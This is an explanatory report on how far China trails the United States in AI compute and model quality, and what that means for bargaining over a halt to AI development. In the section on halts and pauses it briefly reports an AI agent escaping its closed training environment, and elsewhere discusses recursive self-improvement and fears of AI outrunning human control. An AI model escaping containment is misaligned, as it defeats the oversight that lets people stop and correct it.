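# Compute gaps and model-quality gaps in US–China bargaining over a halt to AI development

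## What a halt would stop, and two ways to be ahead in AI

General-purpose AI models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, come mostly from companies in the United States and China. Since 2023 some researchers have argued that these companies should stop making their models more capable until people know how to keep control of them. In 2026 the heads of two leading American developers also began to call for slower progress or agreed limits. A halt is an agreed stop to raising the general capability of AI while existing uses continue. Few companies or states want to stop while their rivals carry on, so discussion of a halt soon turns to a bargain between Washington and Beijing.

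A country can be ahead in AI by having more computing power (compute) or better models. The United States leads China in both, but the two leads look oddly mismatched. It has several times as much compute, while the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by only months.

### What AI chips do

A model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters. Leading models have hundreds of billions or trillions of them. Almost everything a computer does with a model is multiplying and adding these numbers. An AI chip is a processor that does a great many of these operations at once.

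Developers use the chips for training, research experiments and deployment. In training, a computer repeatedly passes text and other data through the model, measures the errors and adjusts the parameters slightly. Developers do this first on very large general datasets (pre-training) and then in further rounds that build particular skills and behaviour (post-training). Research experiments are the trial and error around training, such as testing ideas at small scale, generating artificial data and training models that are never released to the public. Deployment, or inference, means running a finished model to do work. The parameters no longer change, but every answer requires new computation, so serving ten times as many users takes roughly ten times as many chips.

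Experiments use more of AI developers' chips than outsiders tend to assume. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and only about a tenth of that on the final training runs behind released models. At two much smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were about 12% and 23%. These are shares of spending. Experiments leave chips idle more often than big training runs do, so final runs would make up a larger share of the actual computation. Deployment also uses a large share of the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly evenly between research and development and inference.

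A halt would affect these uses unequally. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants superintelligence research stopped. Under the treaty, states would ban large training runs and restrict research into better training methods, which would stop a good part of the experiments. Data centres would go on running existing models, so a country's stock of chips would still matter after signing.

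### How to count compute

The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP, or arithmetic operations, that its chips perform. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was the first model to take more than 10^25 FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), and by 2025 about thirty models had passed that mark, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft treaty.

Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used American AI chip. Scher and colleagues set it at 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, while Epoch AI compares chips on 8-bit numbers when the chips support them. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) gives the example of Google's TPUv7, which does about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

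The conversion counts only peak speed, which matters for any comparison with China. Nvidia designed its H800 chip around American export controls, and Denain and Wu note that it matches the H100's peak speed but has worse memory and slower links to other chips. The conversion therefore treats the two chips as equal, although the H800 is slower in a large training run.

The size of a training run is a total, like kilowatt-hours, while installed compute is a rate, like a power station's capacity. A single H100 at full speed would need about 32 years to perform 10^24 FLOP, and sixteen would need two years. Scher and colleagues rely on this arithmetic in their draft, which bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires any cluster bigger than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) to be in a monitored facility. A banned run on a cluster too small to require monitoring would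 therefore take years.

Installed compute is all the AI chips that a country's firms and state can use for any purpose, whether at home or rented abroad. It is far more than any one training run uses. Epoch AI estimates that a developer with a million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once, and OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Epoch AI also estimated that about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating worldwide at that point, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably used fewer than 4 million of them.

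Much of the rest has little to do with building frontier models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes large fleets that Google and Meta use to choose ads and posts for their users, and others that cloud companies rent out. A ban on large training runs would leave most of the world's AI chips doing what they did before. Epoch's count for China excludes smuggled chips.

### How to judge a model, and why the answer comes in months

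Model quality means how well a country's best models perform on tests and real tasks, regardless of how many copies it can run. Researchers usually measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or assignments with known answers. Independent testers combine several benchmarks into a ranking. Scher and colleagues, for instance, chart the training compute of well-known models alongside their scores on the index from one such tester, Artificial Analysis. Testers also give models real work, such as software projects, to see how long a job they can finish unaided. OpenAI favours a narrower measure, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). The company calls it its "closest approximation of model IQ".

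The methods do not always give the same result. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek came close to OpenAI with a fraction of the training compute, Epoch AI cautioned that this held "at least on some benchmarks".

Compute has a natural zero, so it can be compared by ratio, and nine million H100-equivalents do nine times the arithmetic of one million. But a model that scores 60 on an index is not 20% more capable than one that scores 50, and a benchmark is no longer useful for comparing models once they all get nearly everything right. Differences in model quality can instead be measured in time. The lag is the time since an American model first did as well as today's best Chinese model. Epoch AI also measures in time when it says that any ability that appears at the frontier is likely to be widely available in less than a year, through open models that people can run on a personal computer.

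Measuring the gap in months has its own weakness, because AI can improve more in some months than in others. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer. If he is right, a six-month lag at the end of 2026 is a wider gap in ability than a six-month lag was two years earlier. The measure also works only if the follower keeps advancing. If both countries stop where they are, the follower never reaches the leader's level, and a six-month lag becomes a lasting difference in what their models can do.

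### Recursive self-improvement

Amodei attributed the faster progress to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, known as recursive self-improvement. Fortune (2026) describes the hope that such systems might find new ways to make AI safe, and the fear of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI outruns people's ability to control it. Amodei treats the process as a spectrum, in a passage that *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes at length. The spectrum runs from models writing code that filters training data, which companies have used them to do for years, to models that would build their own successors with no human involved, which Amodei thinks no company should allow.

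This complicates a halt. If models can do AI research, chips assigned to deployment can be used to produce better models. Scher and colleagues argue that once an AI can automate much of AI development, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which would require more invasive controls. Their draft, published in November 2025, was meant to have states stop before that point. By Amodei's account, this automation had begun across the industry within a year, so the line between forbidden training and permitted use is already less clear than the draft assumes.

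### Halt, pause, pacing, evolving limits

Public debate conflates proposals that would stop very different amounts of work. The halt in MIRI's draft could last decades, until researchers have a years-long record of solving safety problems. A pause is a stop that people expect to be short, and one company can make it alone. OpenAI paused in September 2026, suspending training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) escaped its closed training environment.

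Pacing means running frontier research below its maximum speed, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Anthropic's first step is to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the delay could grow. Häggström, who wants development stopped outright, multiplied the 14 days by six further generations of models and got only 84 days of extra time. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, considers stopping or pausing both infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

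Evolving limits are ceilings on how far AI may exceed human ability, and they rise as safety methods improve. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed them on 30 November 2026. Their proposal would require proof of adequate safeguards at each step and use perplexity as the shared measure. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first ceiling should be, who would check, or what would happen to a developer that exceeded it.

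### Why the United States and China

Nearly all the compute used to train frontier models belongs to developers in the United States and China, judging by a chart that the writer Dror Poleg built from Epoch AI's database of notable models. Neither country can gain much by stopping alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country might catch up in a couple of years. They expect most other states to follow if Washington and Beijing agree, so their proposed treaty gives both a veto over its governing council.

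Chips also give the two governments something to inspect. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, supplies the essential machines, so new chips pass through a few places that inspectors could watch. MIRI builds its treaty around chips because hardware is much easier to track than software. Talks between the governments have so far gone no further than modest steps, such as the incident hotline the White House moved to set up with China in September 2026.

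### Two countries, nine to one

Suppose that countries A and B have equally good models, but A has one million H100-equivalents and B has nine million. Someone who asked each country's best model a single question would get equally good answers. However, B could run nine times as many AI agents as A to write software or search computer networks for weaknesses. It could also run the same number of agents as A and give each nine times as much computation per task.

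The two countries' models are equal today, but without a halt B could also use its extra chips to build a better next model. If both countries divide their compute roughly as OpenAI has done, with half for research and development and a tenth of that half for final training runs, A has 50,000 H100-equivalents for its next big model and B has 450,000. If the chips average 30% of their peak speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes A about 78 days and B less than nine. In 78 days, B could train a model with nine times the compute of A's. B can also run nine experiments for each one of A's.

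If A and B sign a halt, B gives up its faster route to better models but keeps its nine agents to A's one, because deployment continues. That ratio may then change, depending on whether the agreement also freezes the number of chips or leaves both countries free to buy more. A escapes a race it would probably lose, but it may remain outnumbered for as long as the halt lasts.

The United States and China are a harder case than A and B because their models are not quite equal either. What would each country give up by agreeing to a halt, compared with what it expects without a deal? How does the answer depend on whether the agreement freezes chips and training runs or caps what models can do?

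## How far China trails in installed compute

The nine-to-one ratio between countries A and B is close to a real estimate. Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has nine times China's AI compute. Other 2026 estimates of the ratio range from six to twelve, and forecasts for 2030 range from three to seventeen. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what analysts count, and the rest comes from things outsiders can't see well, such as how many chips the Chinese company Huawei makes and how many Nvidia chips smugglers bring into China.

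### The published ratios

*China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap*, a May 2025 commentary from the American think tank RAND, gives an early estimate of 77% of AI computing capacity for the United States and 12% for China, counting chips for research, training and deployment. That is a ratio of about 6.4 to 1, although the commentary's text puts the American advantage at "roughly 10 times".

Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, put the ratio of American to Chinese compute between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1 in April 2026 in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*. They define a country's compute as its stock of AI processors, each weighted by how effective it is. In November, Dan Wang's essay *America and China*, in the Hoover Institution publication Freedom Frequency, put the ratio at roughly 7 to 1. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a note on American technology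 controls that the research firm Rhodium Group published on 2 December, implies a starting point of about 6 to 1.

In date order, these figures appear to show the gap growing and then shrinking within months, probably because the analysts were counting different things. Rhodium compares the chips installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including chips they rent in other countries. Its total for China must also include smuggled chips, because a crackdown on smuggling is one of the things that widen the gap in its forecast. Phillips-Robins and Tan's list of what analysts would need to estimate for China covers the chips already installed, the output of Chinese factories, legal imports, the smuggling rate and how long chips last, but not rented chips.

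Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, estimates that Chinese companies get about 30% of their AI compute from data centres abroad, according to Kok, Yew and Ng (2026), in *China’s AI chip crunch deepens after US curbs*. If the April range leaves out all of these rented chips, adding them back lowers 9 to 1 to about 6.3 to 1, and 12 to 1 to about 8.4 to 1. Most of the difference between the April and December figures would then come from whether rented chips are included.

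Installed compute, as defined earlier, includes rented chips, so Rhodium's method of counting China's compute fits better. But its US figure covers only compute in the United States, not what American companies run abroad. Counting both countries the same way would give a ratio somewhat above six.

Policy can depend on which estimate is used. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, has proposed allowing chip exports to China only while American data-centre compute is at least ten times China's. Some sales might go through under the April range, but none would under Rhodium's count.

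### What Washington restricts

The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips, the machines that make them, and foreign factories that could make Chinese-designed chips. China has gotten around each restriction to some extent, which explains a good part of the compute it now has.

The US introduced its chip controls in October 2022. Before then, according to Phillips-Robins and Tan, Washington had generally been content to stay a generation or two ahead. The Biden administration instead set out to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". It banned sales to China of chips above a fixed performance limit, which it lowered over time. According to RAND, errors in the first version's specifications allowed Nvidia to sell slightly modified chips, the A800 and H800. Washington closed that loophole in 2023, but the chips already delivered kept working, and DeepSeek probably trained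 its 2025 models partly on them. Nvidia also continued to sell the H20, a chip suited to deployment, into 2025. That year the company still had 55% of China's AI chip market, by Hutong's figures.

Export controls on chipmaking machines work more slowly than controls on chips, but last longer. Chipmakers use lithography machines to print circuits onto silicon with light, and the densest chips need machines that use extreme ultraviolet light. The first Trump administration moved to keep these out of China in 2018. As a result, SMIC, the Chinese company that manufactures Huawei's chips, cannot pack transistors as tightly as TSMC does for Nvidia, and a chip with fewer transistors does less arithmetic. China is trying to build such machines itself, but in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Somala and Bye (2026) do not expect it to succeed before 2030. Chinese firms have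 found ways round other equipment controls. RAND reports that blacklisted companies built physical bridges to reach advanced machines in neighbouring facilities that were not on the list. Others stockpiled several years' supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, after word of new restrictions leaked in July 2024, five months before they took effect.

A company without good chipmaking machines at home can send its designs to a foreign foundry, a factory that makes chips for other firms. Huawei did this despite the restrictions. TSMC made about three million pieces of Huawei's AI chips for a Chinese proxy company before the breach came to light in 2024, and RAND estimates that they amount to about a million H100-equivalents. In January 2025 the Commerce Department responded with a rule requiring foundries to presume that an advanced chip is a restricted data-centre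 chip unless they can show otherwise. In November 2026 it narrowed the ways they can do so, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

### Huawei makes a twenty-fifth of what Nvidia makes

With foreign chips and foundries restricted, China depends more on what Huawei and SMIC can make. Somala and Bye estimate that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against roughly six million for Nvidia. Huawei's flagship for the year, the Ascend 950, has about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300 and half that of the H100, which Nvidia first shipped in 2022. Huawei's output for the year would therefore provide roughly 1/25 as much compute as Nvidia's. It would equal about 750,000 H100s, which is less than the compute TSMC mistakenly produced for Huawei.

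Other estimates of the per-chip gap are similar. In testimony that the Hudson Institute published in June 2026, Feith said Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and warned that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027.

Huawei can compensate by putting more silicon into each chip, though this raises costs and causes more defects. It is also redesigning its chips to work on shorter, less precise numbers, which AI work increasingly uses and which allow more operations from the same silicon. From 2030 it plans to stack layers of circuitry, but Nvidia is reportedly due to do so in 2028 with denser layers.

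Huawei also links far more chips into one system than Nvidia does, with plans for 8,192 compared with Nvidia's 72 in a rack. A group that large cannot keep every chip connected to every other at full speed, so communication slows with distance. RAND estimated in 2025 that matching a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200s might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs, with a higher power bill and harder engineering. China has plenty of power, but its largest sites are small by American standards. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate from satellite images that Huawei's flagship AI site in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. They expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028.

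Somala and Bye conclude that Huawei will probably still be about four years behind Nvidia in 2030, in both the speed of its chips and the total compute it produces.

China is only six to twelve times behind in installed compute, although its main chipmaker, Huawei, is 25 times behind Nvidia, mainly because much of the hardware Chinese firms use was made outside China. They bought it from Nvidia when that was legal, got it from TSMC through the proxy, smuggled it or rent it abroad. Nvidia also sells to customers outside the US, and Huawei is not the only Chinese chipmaker. If Chinese firms lost these foreign sources, the ratio of installed compute would gradually move towards the ratio of production.

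### The H200 licences

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip with the same peak speed as the H100 and faster memory. Rules issued in January 2026 let Chinese customers buy up to half as many H200s as Nvidia sells in the United States, which Phillips-Robins and Tan say could mean as many as two million. The administration argued that Nvidia would keep its market share while Americans moved on to newer chips.

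The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, found Nvidia's older H200 nearly equal to the newer Blackwell generation on many deployment tasks. Blackwell was up to five times better on the deployment tasks that suit it best, and 1.5 times better in training. A Chinese developer could therefore build a training cluster as capable as an American one for about 50% more money, and IFP thought the state would pay some of the difference. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

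Very little of this has happened. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by April, but Nvidia later stopped shipping them, even though it held some export licences, and Beijing withheld approval for about 600,000 waiting in Hong Kong. Those 600,000 chips have nearly as much peak capacity as Huawei's output for the whole year. The licences could still shrink the gap quickly if both governments want that.

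### Chips rented abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy a B300 could legally rent one in a country such as Malaysia, because export controls applied to where a chip went and placed few limits on who used it over the internet. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in August, after Moonshot AI's model Kimi K3 had drawn attention to the practice, a US agency was mapping how Chinese firms rented chips overseas. The Institute for Progress projected that Chinese firms could access about a million H100-equivalents through overseas rentals by the end of 2026, and 2.8 million a year later.

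The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, announced a rule on 15 November that it said was meant to stop anyone getting round the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect four days later.

It requires a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if the supplier knows they will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the limit is about 760 H100s, a small fraction of the million that Chinese firms could rent. Operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer across several sites,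 because linked data centres count as one.

Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies that operate there. The interim rule is open to public comment until 19 January, and Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on the threshold and on how linked sites are added together.

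Chinese companies felt the effects immediately. Kok and colleagues report that Tencent's president said the loss of computing power could delay a future generation of its Hunyuan model, and that Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its long-term data-centre target. Bankers stopped work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre that was to serve ByteDance, TikTok's owner. Chinese chips are a limited substitute because the chipmaker SMIC is already running at 98% of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the newest chips.

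Chinese companies can still legally build data centres inside the United States and use them from abroad, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

### Smuggled chips

The same article gives the largest published estimate of smuggling into China, more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, based on SemiAnalysis's data. An H100 with its share of the server and cooling draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about a million of them. Newer chips would do more computing on the same power. By that estimate, China has smuggled in at least as much compute as its firms can rent abroad. In 2025, RAND had written that even the highest estimates of smuggling were typically tens of thousands of chips.

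Public trade statistics provide part of the evidence. Taiwan, where most AI servers come from, records the country it ships them to, while China records the country of origin. A server that goes from Taiwan to China through Malaysia therefore appears in China's figures as an import from Taiwan and in Taiwan's as an export to Malaysia. By value, China reports 75 times more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending to China.

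Some mismatch is normal, and the customs category also covers ordinary servers, which China may buy freely. Nanos and his co-authors respond that servers coming through Indonesia and Malaysia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000, far more than ordinary servers, and that the average jumped in 2026. They put the value of this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. The trade figures are good evidence that large numbers of AI servers reach China through Southeast Asia. They do not by themselves establish the 1.5-gigawatt figure, which also rests on private data from SemiAnalysis, and the firm believes the largest flow is re-exports from the United States.

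Direct sightings of banned chips are rarer. Liu reports in *Nvidia's Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network* that the Israeli security firm Lava found 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips, which are banned from export to China, through systems linked to the network of state-owned China Telecom.

Enforcement has been slow, partly for political reasons. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, was under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others pressed to add it to the list of companies that American exporters may not supply without a licence, but the listing stalled for months. The Commerce Department listed Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on 23 November, after press leaks turned the case into a scandal. Nvidia has since reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast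 Asian countries.

### Two forecasts to 2030

Rhodium Group projected the gap in 2030 under two American policies. Under the transactional policy, Trump bargains with Beijing and lets Chinese firms rent compute through the big American cloud companies. Under the strict policy, Washington enforces its limits on renting, cracks down on smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. Each policy has two projections, depending on how well China expands its own chip production. The table gives American compute as a multiple of Chinese compute.

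| American policy | 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese chip production | 2030, strong Chinese chip production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

The size of the gap in 2027 depends almost entirely on China's access to American chips, because factories take years to build. A rough calculation shows the size of the effect. If the million H100-equivalents that Chinese firms can rent abroad are 30% of their compute, they have about 3.3 million in all, and a six-to-one gap means the United States has about 20 million. If the American stock doubles in 2027, Huawei adds another 750,000, and renting grows to 2.8 million, as the Institute for Progress projected before the November rule, the gap at the end of the year is about seven to one. If renting instead stops altogether, the gap is about thirteen to one under the same assumptions. Both results are close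 to Rhodium's.

By 2030 Chinese chip production matters much more, especially under strict enforcement. Under a transactional policy, Chinese firms can rent or buy American chips, so domestic output adds to a large foreign supply, and weak production by Huawei and SMIC widens the gap only from 3:1 to 5:1. Under strict enforcement, Chinese firms have little besides domestic chips, and the same weak production widens the gap from 5:1 to 17:1. The choice of policy therefore makes a large difference if Chinese production is weak and a modest one if it is strong.

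American policy may affect Chinese production, though the table treats them as separate. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and others who oppose tighter controls argue that cutting China off would speed up its own chip industry. If they are right, strict enforcement makes the strong-production column more likely, and a gap of seventeen to one becomes hard to reach. IFP thinks that selling American chips to China would do little to slow its efforts to replace them, which Beijing is pursuing anyway. Somala and Bye's work also weakens Huang's argument, because they describe the main obstacle as a lack of advanced lithography machines, and urgency will not produce those before 2030. If Huawei stays four years behind, strict enforcement would leave the gap nearer seventeen to one than five to one.

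Whether enforcement will be strict is harder to guess. Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle between the two policies, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and technology executives' influence in the White House rises and falls. Huang left Nvidia in November over the Megaspeed scandal and returned as chief executive on the 23rd. Generous licensing could greatly weaken the November rule.

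The gap will probably widen in 2027, as it does under both policies Rhodium considers, though under the transactional one it grows only from about six to seven. After that, it could widen or narrow. The two governments may also disagree about the size of the gap at any given time. For 2025, the Trump administration put Huawei's capacity at 200,000 AI chips, while SemiAnalysis put it at about 800,000.

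## Why Chinese models stay within months of American ones

China has a sixth to a twelfth as much installed compute as the United States, but its models have not fallen years behind. Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every leading model on that index since 2023 has been American, but up to the end of 2025 the best Chinese models trailed by only seven months on average. The lag ranged from four to 14 months.

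### The latest measurements

Estimates for 2026 mostly fall between four and eight months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. Epoch AI instead compared the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and many of which are Chinese, with the best models that companies only sell access to. It found an average lag of four months since January. In July Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and compared it with Claude Fable, then Anthropic's best public model. Chris McGuire said in a Council on Foreign Relations discussion that a joint American and British government assessment put K3 closer to six months behind in cyber capabilities.

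News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look smaller than it does in months. The Next Web (2026) reported Stanford University's figure of 2.7% for March. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3% in October. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the best American and Chinese models scored about 142 and 139 on Epoch's index, according to a chart in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the American think tank SCSP. That three-point gap is only 2%, but it equals two to three months of progress, because the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, by Epoch AI's measurements.

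The result also depends heavily on the test. Kimi K3.1 Pro outscored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index when Moonshot announced it in October, Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* page listed it in fourth place with 55 points. At the end of October the firm added real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more questions that it keeps private to its index. By early December the model had 47 points and was twelfth, while Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65, according to the Chinese entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (2026) in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"). New American releases explain some of the lost places, but the lost points come from the changed index. Qi thinks the new tests exposed a gap that older benchmarks had missed, since a model's ability to work alone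 on long, difficult tasks now matters more than how many facts it can recall.

Developers can also choose which results to publish. K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot reported and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). On Epoch's index, which Moonshot does not control, Fable 5 scored 163 and K3 scored 158. At the long-run pace of 14 points a year, that gap is a lag of a little over four months. But Epoch's average lag of four months in 2026 went with an average gap of eight points, which suggests a pace nearer 24 points a year and a lag for K3 of about two and a half months.

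All these comparisons cover only models that the public can use. Axios reported in November that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than the ones they sell. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, and it did not release a model of the same class for general use until June. Dating the American frontier by public releases would have missed about two months of that lead. Chinese developers may hold models back too, so public comparisons understate the lag only to the extent that American developers hold theirs back longer. This hidden lag matters more for a halt than for commerce, because a country that stops development keeps its companies' unreleased models as well as those on sale.

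The public lag may also be growing. At the end of November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that it could reach nine months, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

### Turning a compute ratio into months

A large compute gap costs surprisingly little time because both sides' compute is growing so fast. Effective training compute is the number of FLOP in a training run, adjusted for better methods that get more out of each one. Suppose that it grows G-fold a year in both countries and that the leader has R times as much as the follower. The follower reaches the leader's present position after t months, where G^(t/12) = R. Solving for t gives

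t = 12 × ln R / ln G

where ln is the natural logarithm. If G is 12, effective compute doubles about every 3.4 months, so a developer with half as much as its rival is 3.4 months behind. The table gives the lag in months for three gaps and three rates of growth.

| Growth per year (G) | 3.5-fold gap | 9-fold gap | 16-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 9.3 | 16.4 | 20.7 |
| 12-fold | 6.0 | 10.6 | 13.4 |
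| 30-fold | 4.4 | 7.8 | 9.8 |

The 12-fold rate is illustrative. It would hold if, for example, developers used four times as many FLOP each year and better methods made each FLOP worth three times as much. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold compute lead with a lead of one to two years. The formula gives 11 months at 12-fold annual growth, and two years only if growth is about threefold.

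Growth has probably sped up in 2026, including in pre-training. According to Qi, the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. If effective compute in both countries had sped up by that much, the 12-fold rate would become about 110-fold. A 3.5-fold gap would then mean a lag of about three months, and a ninefold gap a lag of under six, though the difference in ability between the two countries' models would be as large as before. The formula assumes that both countries grow at the same rate, and METR's estimate covers only one American company. If only the leader speeds up, the lag grows every month.

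The formula does not fit past training runs closely. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-5 and that Moonshot used 4.2 × 10^24 for Kimi K2 Thinking, which it released three months later. At 12-fold growth, that gap of almost 16 to 1 should produce a lag of about 13 months. The average Chinese lag was seven months, so Chinese developers seem to get nearly four times as much out of each FLOP as the formula predicts. That factor is rough because Epoch rates its GPT-5 figure as speculative. Some American developers also used compute inefficiently. Epoch estimates that xAI used 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, about 120 times as much as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking, but Grok 4 scored only two points higher.

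### Few runs and shared methods

The formula uses the compute ratio between the developers of the best models, which can differ a lot from the ratio between countries. Heim, in *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, compares chips to production lines. A manufacturer with fewer lines can still make one flagship product, but it makes fewer units and has less room to try new products. At 30% of peak speed, 100,000 H100-equivalents, about 3% of the roughly 3.3 million that Chinese firms have by the estimate above, would finish a run the size of GPT-5's in under four weeks. American compute is divided among several rival developers and much other work. If a Chinese developer has a share of its country's compute about two and a half times as large as an American developer's share of American compute, a national ratio of 9 to 1 shrinks to 3.5 to 1 between the two developers.

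In practice, Chinese developers have not concentrated their compute that much. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI. Heim also expected China to match American model quality in 2025, but the gap on Epoch's index grew from about three points in January to about nine in November.

Open releases let Chinese developers share some of the cost. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* reports that people at Chinese labs told a visitor that DeepSeek publishes a strong pre-trained model and the others do their own post-training on it. Several companies can then compete at the frontier while only one pays for the largest training run. This does not explain Moonshot's success, since its Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4.

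Methods also spread from American developers to Chinese ones. Researchers change jobs and talk to one another, and once a company has shown that something works, others know it is worth trying. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several developers released similar models within months, sometimes using several times less training compute. Within seven months, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins.

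Epoch doubts that copying makes up for much of the compute gap. A method can offset the gap only if it helps the developer with less compute more than it helps the leader. Published methods help both, since American developers read DeepSeek's papers too. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a training run, during which the leader would move on. Epoch also thinks the big developers probably have the best researchers. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for prices. Distillation is Epoch's best candidate for something that helps the follower more than the leader.

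### How much distillation explains

In distillation, a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. It sends the stronger model many tasks and adds the responses to its training data. For a programming task, Qi explains, the final code may be less useful than the record of how the strong model found the fault, ran tests and changed its plan when they failed. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission, often through fake accounts.

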